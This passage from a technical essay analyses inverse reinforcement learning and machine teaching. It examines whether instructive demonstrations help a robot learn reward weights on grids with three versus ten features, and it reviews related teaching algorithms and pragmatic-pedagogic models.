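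The bound also assumes that the robot faces the same situation as the person, but the robot on the grid starts from a random cell. In the earlier corridor with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, walking to A was the better demonstration for a robot that would later start at A, but the ordinary walk to B would be better for a robot that would start at B. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't include the robot's starting position.

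Another approximation is using one path to represent an average over many. No single path in the three-path corridor has counts of (0.96, 4.39). With a hundred demonstrations, the person could match these counts closely by going to B in 78 of them, to A in 15, and to both in 7, but with only one they have to choose the path whose counts are closest.

The teacher is trying to teach the robot with one well-chosen path, whereas a robot that learned from a random sample of an expert's behaviour might need many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng calculated how many are enough for their own algorithm. With two features, their formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for a 95 per cent chance that the robot falls short of the expert by no more than a tenth of the maximum possible reward. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer would often be enough.

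### Knowing how the robot learns

A teacher needs to know which features the robot uses, which IRL algorithm it runs, and how reliable it expects people to be to compute φ_θ. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) notes that most algorithms for choosing demonstrations assume the teacher has similar knowledge, and studies what a teacher can do without it. In that setting, the teacher doesn't know how the robot updates its estimate and sees only limited evidence of what the robot has learned so far, so the teacher also has to estimate the robot's current policy.

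Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed one teacher that knows everything about how the learner works and another that knows very little. Both choose each new demonstration based on the learner's current policy, so they can correct mistakes as they go, which a teacher with a single demonstration can't do. In a driving simulator, learners learned much faster from these teachers than from an uninformative one. However, the proof that the learner converges covers only the teacher with full knowledge.

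The problem can be more serious if the robot doesn't know which features matter. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) defined the "teaching risk", which measures how bad a policy could be even though it looks optimal to the learner. If the risk is high, they suggest that the teacher change the learner's view of the world, not just give more demonstrations. This problem doesn't arise on the grid, because both players know where the landmarks are.

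### Teaching for reward and teaching for accuracy

Many methods for choosing demonstrations simply aim to make the robot's estimate as accurate as possible. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents a teaching algorithm that searches for the demonstrations that rule out the most values of the reward parameters θ. It measures progress by drawing many values of θ at random and counting how many are still consistent with what the robot has seen.

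In one task, a robot has to reach a target on a map where crossing dark ground carries a much larger penalty than crossing light ground. The teacher starts the demonstration where a short route over dark ground is almost as good as a long route over light ground. Taking the long route from there shows the robot that the penalty for dark ground is large enough to justify the detour. From most other starting points, the choice of route would have been obvious and revealed much less. Across two tasks on this map, a robot shown demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well.

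Every demonstration in Cakmak and Lopes's experiments is still expert behaviour, because the teacher chooses only where it starts and, if several routes are equally good, which one to show. The person on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid always starts in the middle, so they usually have to give up some reward to show the robot more. Cakmak and Lopes don't need a reward term like φ(τ)·θ, because their teacher isn't trying to earn reward during the lesson. The model of human teaching in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) likewise scores a demonstration by how strongly it convinces an observer of the right goal.

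Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call efficient learning the "objective" of this earlier work on teaching, but only a "property" of the best behaviour in CIRL. Teaching for accuracy and teaching for reward can lead to different lessons, even when the lesson itself sacrifices almost no reward. Suppose that θ = 0.4 in the factory and the robot expects an expert. If the person makes two staples, the robot estimates θ at 0.25. If they make one of each, it estimates θ at 0.5, which is closer to the truth, so a teacher who cared only about accuracy would make one of each. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50, whereas after the less accurate lesson it would make 90 staples, worth 54. Including the person's own turn, the more accurate lesson earns 4.2 less reward.

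## How much better did the robot learn, with three features and with ten?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their teaching rule in simulation, measuring how much reward the robot lost and how accurately it estimated the reward function. They predicted that a robot running IRL would do significantly better after an instructive demonstration than after an expert one.

### The experiment

Each feature on the grid is a *radial basis function*, whose value is highest at a fixed point and falls off smoothly with distance. The program draws each weight at random between −1 and 1.

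The person demonstrates for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the path it saw to get a single estimate, θ̂, and acts on that estimate for the second half, starting from a random cell.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones, which the person chose using the rule that trades reward against closeness to the target feature counts. They ran this comparison on grids with three features and with ten. They tested each of the four conditions on 500 random values of θ, using the same values for both strategies so that neither had an easier set.

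### Three ways to score the robot

The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on θ̂ instead of θ.

The second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Here it compares the paths that the maximum-entropy model predicts under the robot's estimate with those it predicts under the true parameters:

KL = Σ P(τ | θ̂) log [P(τ | θ̂) / P(τ | θ)], summed over all paths τ.

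It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and it grows as they diverge.

The third was the squared distance between the rewards that θ̂ and θ produce. (The paper's table labels this as the distance between the parameters themselves, but the text describes a distance between rewards, which fits the numbers better. Two random sets of three weights between −1 and 1 have an average squared distance of 2 and a maximum of 12, whereas the average in one three-feature condition was 9.7.)

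These measures can rank two estimates differently. Take the three-path corridor again, with θ = (0.6, 0.9), λ = 1, and a robot that starts in the middle with six moves:

| Robot's estimate | Regret | KL divergence | Squared distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.23 |

In the first estimate, both weights are a third of their true size. The robot still goes to B, so it loses no reward, even though its estimate is far from the true rewards. The second estimate is closer to the true rewards but puts the two places in the wrong order, so the robot goes to A. Because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* evaluates a lesson by how much reward the learner loses and doesn't require the learner to recover the exact weights.

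The measures agreed only weakly in the grid experiment too, where Hadfield-Menell reports a Cronbach's α of 0.47. This statistic approaches 1 when measures rise and fall together. For three measures on a common scale, 0.47 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23. Hadfield-Menell analysed each measure in the grid experiment separately, but averaged the answers into one score in a questionnaire study in the same dissertation, where α was 0.97.

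### Instructive demonstrations won on every measure

These are the averages, with lower numbers better:

| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, a robot that saw an instructive demonstration did almost as well as one that knew θ from the start. With ten features it still lost some reward, but only about a quarter as much as after an expert demonstration.

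Hadfield-Menell ran an analysis of variance on each measure. The F statistic compares the variation that the person's strategy explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. F was above 962 for all three measures, with p below .0001. The p-value is not very impressive by itself, since a simulation can produce as many runs as anyone wants, but F can also be used to estimate the size of the effect. With 500 values of θ at each feature count, an F of 962 means that the average advantage of teaching was about as large as its standard deviation from one θ to the next. That is a big effect, but the expert demonstration may still have been the better lesson for some values of θ.

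With ten features, teaching reduced regret by 73 per cent but the squared distance by only 13 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that regret was low even when the robot's inferred reward function was inaccurate. A robot can be wrong about the rewards and still go to the right place, as with the estimate of (0.2, 0.3) in the corridor.

### Did teaching help less with ten features?

The answer depends on the measure, and on whether we count the reduction in points or as a share of the expert's score:

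| Measure | Reduction, 3 features | Reduction, 10 features | Share removed, 3 features | Share removed, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.1 | 11.8 | 98% | 73% |
| KL divergence | 5.4 | 3.8 | 98% | 61% |
| Squared distance | 8.7 | 2.0 | 90% | 13% |

Hadfield-Menell reports an *interaction* between the person's strategy and the number of features for KL divergence and squared distance, meaning that teaching helped more with three features than with ten. Hadfield-Menell reports no such interaction for regret, where the reductions with three and ten features were nearly equal. In a follow-up test that corrects for multiple comparisons (Tukey's HSD), instructive demonstrations were still better with both three and ten features.

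The dissertation interprets the interaction as evidence that teaching is easier with three features. A version of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reports the same averages but interprets them the opposite way. It describes the gap as "especially large" with ten features and explains that an instructive path is more informative when there are more parameters to learn. Only the gap in regret is larger with ten features, by just 0.7 points.

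The dissertation's reading is better supported. With ten features, teaching removed a smaller share of the error on all three measures and a smaller absolute amount on two of them. The raw regret figures are also hard to compare across grids, because a grid with more features tends to have more reward to gain or lose. But neither version of the analysis includes a separate test of why the results differed, so "easier to teach" is more a plausible description of the result than an explanation of it.

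### How competent should the robot expect the person to be?

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be, from about 0.001 to 10. The robot's regret after instructive demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values.

If λ is too small, the robot expects near-random behaviour whatever the person wants, so it learns almost nothing from the path. If λ is too large, it expects the same optimal path for many different values of θ, so the person can't show it which value is right.

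We can see both problems in the feature counts that the teacher aims for. Suppose two people in the three-path corridor both like B, with a weight of 0.9. One also likes A, with a weight of 0.6, and the other dislikes it, with a weight of −0.6. This is how much total closeness to A the robot would expect from each of them, on average:

| λ | Person who likes A | Person who dislikes A | Difference |
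|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.37 | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.24 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

At λ = 0.01 the robot expects both teachers to wander about the same amount, and at λ = 5 it expects both to go straight to B. In both cases the teachers have nearly the same target, so they would give nearly the same lesson. At λ = 0.5 their targets are far apart, so the robot can learn something about A from the time a teacher spends near it.

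So a designer who wants people to be able to teach a robot shouldn't have it assume that they are perfect, even if they are very good at the task. The follow-up doesn't give a value of λ to use in general, since the best value depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the path. It's also hard to tell how much regret a bad choice of λ would add, because the plot shows regret on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't match the averages in the main experiment.

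### Was the expert a fair comparison?

Some of the expert's regret may come from a mismatch that has little to do with teaching. The robot's IRL method assumes that the person makes mistakes, but the simulated expert makes none. A robot can misread flawless behaviour, as in the earlier example, where a perfect walk to B raised the robot's belief that the person disliked A. A useful third condition would have been a person who makes mistakes at exactly the rate the robot expects, without trying to teach. The λ follow-up doesn't show how much this mismatch matters, because it covers only the instructive demonstrations.

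A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the expert also gave only one demonstration and, if so, whether this could explain the results. It could explain a good deal. If a perfect expert repeated the demonstration from the same cell, and no two paths were tied for best, the robot would see the same path again and learn nothing new. But if the expert made mistakes at the rate the robot expected, their average feature counts over many demonstrations would approach the teacher's target, and the robot would end up with a good estimate without deliberate teaching. Teaching helps most when there are few demonstrations, and this experiment used only one.

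The expert's demonstrations may also have taught the robot less because they all started in the middle. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a grid of six cells, one of them grey and best avoided. An optimal path from one cell leaves open the possibility that grey and white cells are equally bad. An optimal path from the top right corner goes around the grey cell and narrows down the weights as much as seeing the best action in every cell would. An expert who demonstrated from several places might therefore have closed part of the gap without giving up any reward.

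The instructive teacher had some advantages of its own:

- It had a perfect model of how the robot learned. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that experience of training robots does help with giving them better information, because it becomes possible to predict the mistakes their inference will make. But few users have that experience.
- It used a value of η tuned in advance. If the tuning included η = 0, the teacher could always fall back on expert behaviour when teaching didn't pay. Tuning makes it unsurprising that the teacher did at least as well, though it doesn't explain why the difference was so large.

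The experiment may have understated the benefit of teaching, because the rule only approximates the best response, and an exact best response would earn at least as much total reward. But the regret figures cover only the robot's half of the game. They leave out the reward the person gave up during the demonstration, which also counts in CIRL. The person's half is as long as the robot's, so this loss could be substantial, and without knowing it we can't work out how much the pair gained overall.

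Finally, the experiment involved no people. Another reviewer objected to the lack of real data and wasn't convinced that the model would be useful in practice. I think the result shows only that teaching can help an IRL robot a great deal when the teacher knows the robot well and has one chance to show it something.

### An attempt to repeat the experiment

Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse, in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment for a course at École Polytechnique. They had no code to work from, so many of the choices were their own. They used a 10-by-10 grid, gave the person and the robot eight steps each, and ran the simulation 50 times, again with three and ten features.

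Drieux and colleagues also found that instructive demonstrations generally led to better estimates in their version, but they call their results "less conclusive" than the original ones because the spread was large, especially for regret. The two sets of results may still be consistent, because some values of θ are much harder to learn than others. Regret can therefore vary widely within each strategy even if one strategy is reliably better for the same θ. Hadfield-Menell's analysis compared the strategies on the same values of θ, whereas Drieux and colleagues base their caution on the spread around each average.

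Drieux and colleagues also used a different target for their teacher. The original rule uses the average feature counts that the robot would expect from an imperfect person, while theirs uses the average counts of optimal paths from every cell on the grid. The demonstration starts in the middle, so this average may differ from what the robot expects to see. A weaker result could reflect this change, the smaller number of runs, or a real weakness in the original finding, and we can't tell which from their experiment.

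Drieux and colleagues also argue that the original 2016 experiment is closer to optimal teaching than to a collaborative game, since the robot does nothing until the lesson is over. They wrote a solver for a version in which both players steer the same object and the robot learns as they go, with each weight equal to −1, 0 or 1. In one example, a single move by the human was enough to show the robot that the upper spot was good. In another, the robot stepped the wrong way because the human hadn't yet revealed a bad spot, then corrected itself after the human's later moves, which the robot in the 2016 experiment had no chance to do.

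Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with any other number of features. Two feature counts are enough to show that the advantage of teaching can change, but not whether it shrinks steadily as features are added or levels off after ten.

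## Why might teaching become harder as reward features are added?

On the grid, teaching removed a smaller share of the robot's error with ten features than with three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test why. The teacher may have had more to convey, or may have run out of time because the demonstration wasn't any longer with ten features. The teacher may also have found it harder to plan a good lesson.

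Each added feature gives the teacher more to convey. Suppose that each feature is either safe or dangerous, so θ only has to record which. Three features then allow 2³ = 8 reward functions, and ten allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Showing that one feature is safe halves the list, so in the best case the robot needs three such facts with three features and ten with ten, even though the list is 128 times longer. But the weights on the grid can be any number between −1 and 1, so the robot also has to learn how good or bad each feature is compared with the others.

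### Every comparison cuts the space of rewards in half

If a demonstration τ is optimal, it earns at least as much reward as any other path τ′ that the person could have taken from the same place. For a linear reward, this means

θ · (φ(τ) − φ(τ′)) ≥ 0.

The inequality splits the possible values of θ into two halves and rules out one of them. In the five-cell corridor, the possible values form a square. A's weight, θ₁, runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and B's weight, θ₂, runs from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The person goes to B, which gives feature counts of (0, 5.5).

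- They could have gone to A instead, with counts of (5.5, 0). So −5.5θ₁ + 5.5θ₂ ≥ 0, which means θ₂ ≥ θ₁. This cuts the square along its rising diagonal and keeps the upper-left half.
- They could have stayed in the middle, with counts of (0, 0). So 5.5θ₂ ≥ 0, which keeps the top half.
- They could have visited A and then B, with counts of (2, 1.5). So −2θ₁ + 4θ₂ ≥ 0, which means θ₂ ≥ θ₁/2. Every θ that satisfies the other two inequalities satisfies this one as well, so it rules out nothing new.

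The remaining values are the three eighths found earlier, and they form a wedge.

Every cut passes through the centre, because doubling θ doesn't change which path is best. With three features, the square becomes a cube and the cuts become planes. Two planes through the centre always share a line, and θ can lie anywhere on that line, on either side of the centre, without breaking either inequality. Ruling out half of the line takes a third plane that crosses it. With ten features, nine cuts always leave at least one such line. The teacher therefore needs at least ten independent cuts, meaning that none of their differences in feature counts is a combination of the others.

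Ten independent cuts to the space of possible weights may still tell the robot little about each weight. If each cut shows only whether a different weight is positive or negative, together they rule out all but 1/1,024 of the space, but the robot still can't tell whether one good place is slightly better than another or a hundred times better.

Demonstrations usually produce plenty of inequalities. If the person chooses among four directions at each of ten steps, comparing each move with the three alternatives gives 30. But many of these may be redundant, like the third one in the corridor, or may all concern the same few features.

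Stronger feedback gives a lower limit on how many paths the human must compare. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers comparisons that state how much better one path is than another, so each comparison gives an equation instead of an inequality. In the best case, comparing p + 1 well-chosen paths is then enough to learn p weights, which means four paths for three features and eleven for ten. According to the paper, teaching will probably take significantly more paths in practice, since nobody usually knows which paths to choose or whether the reward is really linear.

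### The fewest demonstrations that teach a task

The robot only needs a θ that leads to the right behaviour, not the exact one. The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all θ for which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell showed that this set is what remains after making the cuts that the policy implies in every state. A demonstration visits only some states, so it makes only some of the cuts and usually leaves a larger set.

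The six-cell grid with one grey cell, from Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows the difference. Let θ₁ be the weight of a white cell and θ₂ the weight of the grey one, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. From the top right corner, the direct route to the exit crosses the grey cell, and the detour crosses only white cells but is two steps longer. The detour is the better route if

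θ₁(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ θ₁ + γθ₂ + γ²θ₁,

which simplifies to θ₂ ≤ 2.539θ₁. White cells have a negative weight, so this means that the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. If both weights start out anywhere between −1 and 1, the detour leaves 4.9 per cent of the possible values, which is exactly the equivalence class of the full policy. A less informative demonstration, which shows only that the grey cell is no better than a white one, leaves 12.5 per cent.

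Larger tasks usually need several demonstrations. Brown and Niekum noticed that finding the fewest is an example of the *set-cover problem*, in which the aim is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the cuts that define the equivalence class, and each demonstration covers some of them. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

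1. Find the optimal policy and all the cuts it implies.
2. Remove the redundant cuts.
3. Generate an optimal demonstration from each possible starting state and list the cuts it makes.
4. Choose the demonstration that makes the most cuts still missing, and repeat until none are missing.

This greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum give it an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, which in the standard result refers to coverage. If the smallest set has five demonstrations, the first five greedy choices cover at least 63 per cent of the cuts, and the algorithm may need a few more to cover the rest.

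*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which adapts SCOT to teach people, gives an example with three features. A robot delivers a package in ten actions, two of which it takes to get around some mud. If each action costs 1, this shows that the delivery is worth at least 10 and that the mud costs at least 2. The true cost of the mud is 3, but the demonstration would look the same if it were 300. To rule out the higher cost, the teacher would need a second map, such as one where the robot walks through the mud because avoiding it would take four extra actions. Each weight may need both a lower and an upper bound, so the number of demonstrations can grow faster than the number of features.

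Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with Cakmak and Lopes's method, which relies on random samples of θ. They used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single cell with the best move from it:

| Method | Cells shown | Wrong moves after learning | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |
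| Random cells | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The robot learned nearly the whole policy from a well-chosen fifth of the cells, but got one cell in ten wrong when the same number of cells were chosen at random.

Brown and Niekum then varied the number of features on 6-by-6 grids, using six-step demonstrations. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose. The number chosen by Cakmak and Lopes's method levelled off and even fell slightly, and with ten or more features the method consistently underestimated how many demonstrations the robot needed.

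The sampling method fails because the correct region becomes too small for random samples to hit reliably. Suppose the ten weights came in five pairs, and the robot had to learn each pair as precisely as the white and grey weights above. The correct region would cover 0.049⁵ of the space, or about three ten-millionths. Out of a million random values of θ, an average of fewer than one would land there, compared with about 49,000 for a single pair, so sampling couldn't show whether a lesson was finished.

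Of the later work, this experiment bears most directly on the difference between three and ten features because it varies the number of features. It also uses linear rewards on a grid and a simulated learner. If a task with more features needs more demonstrations, a single demonstration should leave more of the reward unclear as features are added. But Brown and Niekum's learner assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes, so it learns only from which moves are best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot expects mistakes, so the teacher can convey how good a place is through the time spent there. A single path can therefore teach their robot things that Brown and Niekum's learner couldn't learn from it.

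### Ten places in one short walk

A teacher who shows how valuable places are by spending time at them needs enough time to visit them. Suppose the places are in a row, two moves apart, and a teacher with 12 moves starts at the first. Walking to all of them takes four moves if there are three places, which leaves eight moves to spend at them. With ten places, it would take 18 moves, more than the teacher has.

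The teacher doesn't have to visit every place. On the grid, about half the weights are negative, and the teacher also teaches by staying away from bad places. But when the teacher has too little time, the robot can't tell whether the teacher avoided a place because it was bad or because it was too far away.

Ten landmarks on a grid of the same size also lie closer together than three, so a short walk passes more of them. This saves time, but each step changes several features at once. If two landmarks are side by side, the robot can tell that the person likes the area but not which landmark they like. The number of pairs the robot could confuse in this way rises from three with three features to 45 with ten. This confusion may reduce reward only slightly, since a robot that credits the wrong landmark still goes to the right area. That would help explain why, with ten features, teaching reduced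 regret much more than it reduced the squared distance between rewards.

Adding a feature doesn't always add a whole new unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives error bounds for maximum-likelihood IRL, the family of methods that includes the one the robot uses on the grid. The bounds depend on an "effective dimension", which compares how much the features vary across the expert's demonstrations with how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate of θ moves away from the best one. If the two match exactly, the effective dimension is the number of features. This supports the idea that more features make IRL harder, but the bounds apply to randomly sampled demonstrations, not to one chosen by a teacher.

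*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, if every carpeted room in a building is warm and every bare room is cold, every path spends as much time on carpet as in warmth, so the robot can learn only the sum of the two features' weights. Adding 1 to the weight of carpet and subtracting 1 from the weight of warmth changes none of the comparisons between paths. But in a building with a cold carpeted room, the same change could reverse the person's preference between two paths. The proof generalises this by finding a change to θ that affects no comparison in one environment but reverses a comparison in another.

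The remedy is to teach in several environments. Larian and colleagues extended SCOT to first pick the layouts that allow the most new cuts, then pick the feedback within them. On 6-by-6 grids, demonstrations from an average of four or five layouts were enough for the robot to lose no reward on layouts it had never seen. The same amount of feedback from randomly chosen layouts left substantial regret.

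Larian and colleagues also found that, with five pieces of feedback on a grid with two features, demonstrations ruled out more rewards than comparisons between pairs of paths, because each demonstration shows which of all the available moves is best in each state it visits. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more because they can rank two bad paths against each other, which an optimal demonstration never does.

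The experiment doesn't prove that lack of time caused the weaker result with ten features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the teacher the same number of steps on grids with three features and grids with ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too little time from the effect of having more weights to convey. A better test would lengthen the demonstration on the ten-feature grids. If teaching then removed as much of the error as it did with three features, lack of time would be the likelier explanation.

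### When the teacher and the robot see different features

So far, the robot has known which features matter and has had to learn only their weights. As tasks become more complicated, the robot is less likely to know all the features that matter. For example, a driver may care about ten things when the car has sensors for only three of them.

Haug and colleagues' *teaching risk* measures this problem. It is the length of the part of θ that the learner's features can't express, after θ is scaled to length 1. If the learner simply lacks some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of those features' squared weights. A learner with three features has a risk of 0 if those are the only features, and √0.7, or about 0.84, if they are three of ten equally important ones.

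When the learner copies a demonstration perfectly as far as it can tell, the true reward of its behaviour can still differ from the teacher's by up to

teaching risk × distance between their full feature counts.

More demonstrations don't reduce the teaching risk, because it depends only on the learner's features and the true θ.

Their example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent must move left or right at every step, and the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert walks to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step. To this learner, alternating between the first two cells looks the same, but it earns −0.75. A more cautious teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, earning 0.25. A learner that matches what it saw of this demonstration can do no worse than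 −0.25, by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left. The expert's demonstration is therefore riskier, even though the learner tries to copy it faithfully.

This learner also can't explain the expert's behaviour. If the middle cell were good, the expert should stay near it, and if it were bad, an expert who started on the left should never cross it. Haug and colleagues proved that, under a technical assumption, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can represent.

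The solution is to give the learner more features, for example by adding a sensor. In the five-cell example, the teaching risk starts at 1, its maximum, because the only cell that the learner can detect is worth nothing. Adding a sensor for the rightmost cell reduces the risk to 0.77, and adding one for the leftmost cell reduces it to 0.45. Haug and colleagues proposed an algorithm that always adds the feature that reduces the risk most. On grids with 100 features, it did much better than adding features at random and almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature.

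They also found that learners often did well despite a high teaching risk, especially when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones. A robot with plenty of time needs to know only one good place to go. This is another reason regret can stay low when the robot has learned only a few of many features.

Sometimes it is the teacher who can't see the features. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this with 164 pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each but couldn't see their values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either replayed the round as a demonstration or sent chat messages. All teachers saw the values, but only some saw the colours and shapes. These were the average final scores:

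| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Chat | 100 | 59 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so chat didn't help on average when the teacher couldn't see the colours and shapes. Demonstrations worked equally well in both conditions. This doesn't contradict Haug and colleagues' result, because these learners could see everything they needed to explain the teacher's choices.

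Demonstrations taught learners less precisely. Sumers and colleagues modelled each learner's preferences with 19 features: four colours, three shapes and their 12 combinations. A teacher who picks up a pink circle could like pink things, circles, or only pink circles. After demonstrations, learners tended to value circles in general. Only learners who had chatted with a teacher who saw the colours and shapes gave enough extra weight to pink circles, the most valuable objects. People who played alone and could see the values averaged 168, so none of the teaching methods came close to conveying everything.

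Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines the two for robots. A language model uses an instruction to identify which parts of the situation matter, and the robot then learns a reward that ignores the rest. This leaves fewer features for the robot to learn about from the demonstration.

These studies suggest that adding features could be an even bigger problem outside the simulation. Mismatched features and the limits of demonstration compared with language cannot explain the original result on the grid, because both players knew all the features and the teacher could only demonstrate.

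### The work of planning a lesson

More features also make it harder for the teacher to choose a demonstration. If each weight can take 21 values, θ has 9,261 possible values with three features and about 17 trillion with ten. A teacher who planned exactly would have to track the robot's belief about all of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' teacher avoids this by aiming for target feature counts, but a single path still has to match ten counts instead of three. The squared distance from the target also adds up over the features, so adding features may change the best trade-off between reward and teaching. Aiming for target feature counts only approximates the best response, which may explain some of the regret that remained with ten features.

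People also can't pay attention to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen. The person may carefully avoid the hot stove but fail to keep the knife away from people. Merker and colleagues model this uneven attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient. If a feature's coefficient is zero, the robot can't learn anything about that feature's weight from the person's demonstrations. A robot that assumes equal attention to every feature could conclude that the person doesn't care about a feature they overlooked.

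Merker and colleagues' robot asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in the neglected features, because another demonstration would put the work back on someone who has already struggled. The robot keeps what it learned about the features demonstrated well, relearns the neglected ones from scratch, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulations with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, this method did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions. But limited attention can't explain the difference between three and ten features on the grid, because the teacher there was a program that tracked every feature.

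Planning is harder still when the robot also adapts to the teacher. In a full CIRL game, the coordinator that plans for both players has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ. With four actions and the eight reward functions from the safe-or-dangerous example, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible rules for a single move. With 1,024 reward functions, the number of rules has 617 digits. Malik and colleagues avoided searching through every rule by using the fact that the human knows θ. For any given robot plan, their method finds the human's best action separately for each θ, which means checking 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 options. The number of reward functions still doubles with every safe-or-dangerous feature, but the method made it possible to solve larger games, in which the robot can expect the human to teach.

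## What does a robot gain by expecting to be taught?

In the experiments so far, only the human adapted. The instructive demonstrator on the grid planned around a robot running IRL, while the robot assumed it was watching an ordinary, imperfect expert. A robot that makes this assumption is *literal*. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the human is *pedagogic*, meaning that they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. It can therefore draw conclusions from actions that a literal robot would learn little from, and even from the human doing nothing.

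But each player's best strategy then depends on the other's. The human can't choose an informative action without knowing how the robot will interpret it, and the robot can't interpret the action without knowing how the human chose it.

### Two strategies that define each other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, expressed this circular relationship in equations. They start from the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often, but they let the value of an action depend on the robot's belief b as well as on the state s:

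P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Here a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's, which the human sees before choosing. Q is the total reward that the pair can expect from then on. After seeing a_H, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with the same probabilities as the likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) × b(θ).

The robot's next action will depend on its new belief, b′, so Q depends on b′ too. The human's probabilities depend on Q, and b′ depends on those probabilities. A solution has to satisfy all of these conditions at once, which makes it a *fixed point*. Fisac and colleagues call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

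The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is small enough to work through. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, while a second shape needs both at the side. The human goes first, and the pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. In this example, β = 1 and the robot starts with a 20 per cent belief in the second shape.

Suppose the robot will always add its own block at the side. Someone who wants the second shape then scores 2 by placing their block at the side and 0 by placing it on top, and the scores are reversed for someone who wants the L. Each of them makes the better choice 88 per cent of the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the second shape rises from 20 to 65 per cent, so its best reply is to add another block there, which is consistent with the strategy we supposed.

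A much less useful pair of strategies is also a fixed point. If the robot responds to a block at the side by finishing the L, the position of the first block doesn't affect the final score, whichever shape the human wants. The human then chooses at random, the robot's belief stays at 20 per cent, and finishing the L is its best reply. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a game can have several fixed points, so a person and a robot would also need a way to settle on the same one.

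For longer games, Fisac and colleagues work backwards. On the last turn Q is just the reward, so they can find a fixed point for that turn, use the result to compute Q for the turn before, and continue to the start. The method assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes. Real people can only estimate this from the robot's behaviour, and the randomness in the human's choices is meant to account for errors in those estimates.

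The idea comes from a model of human teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which the teacher tries to give the learner correct beliefs. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the human cares only about the shared reward, and teaches only when a better-informed robot would earn more of it.

### Soup or salad

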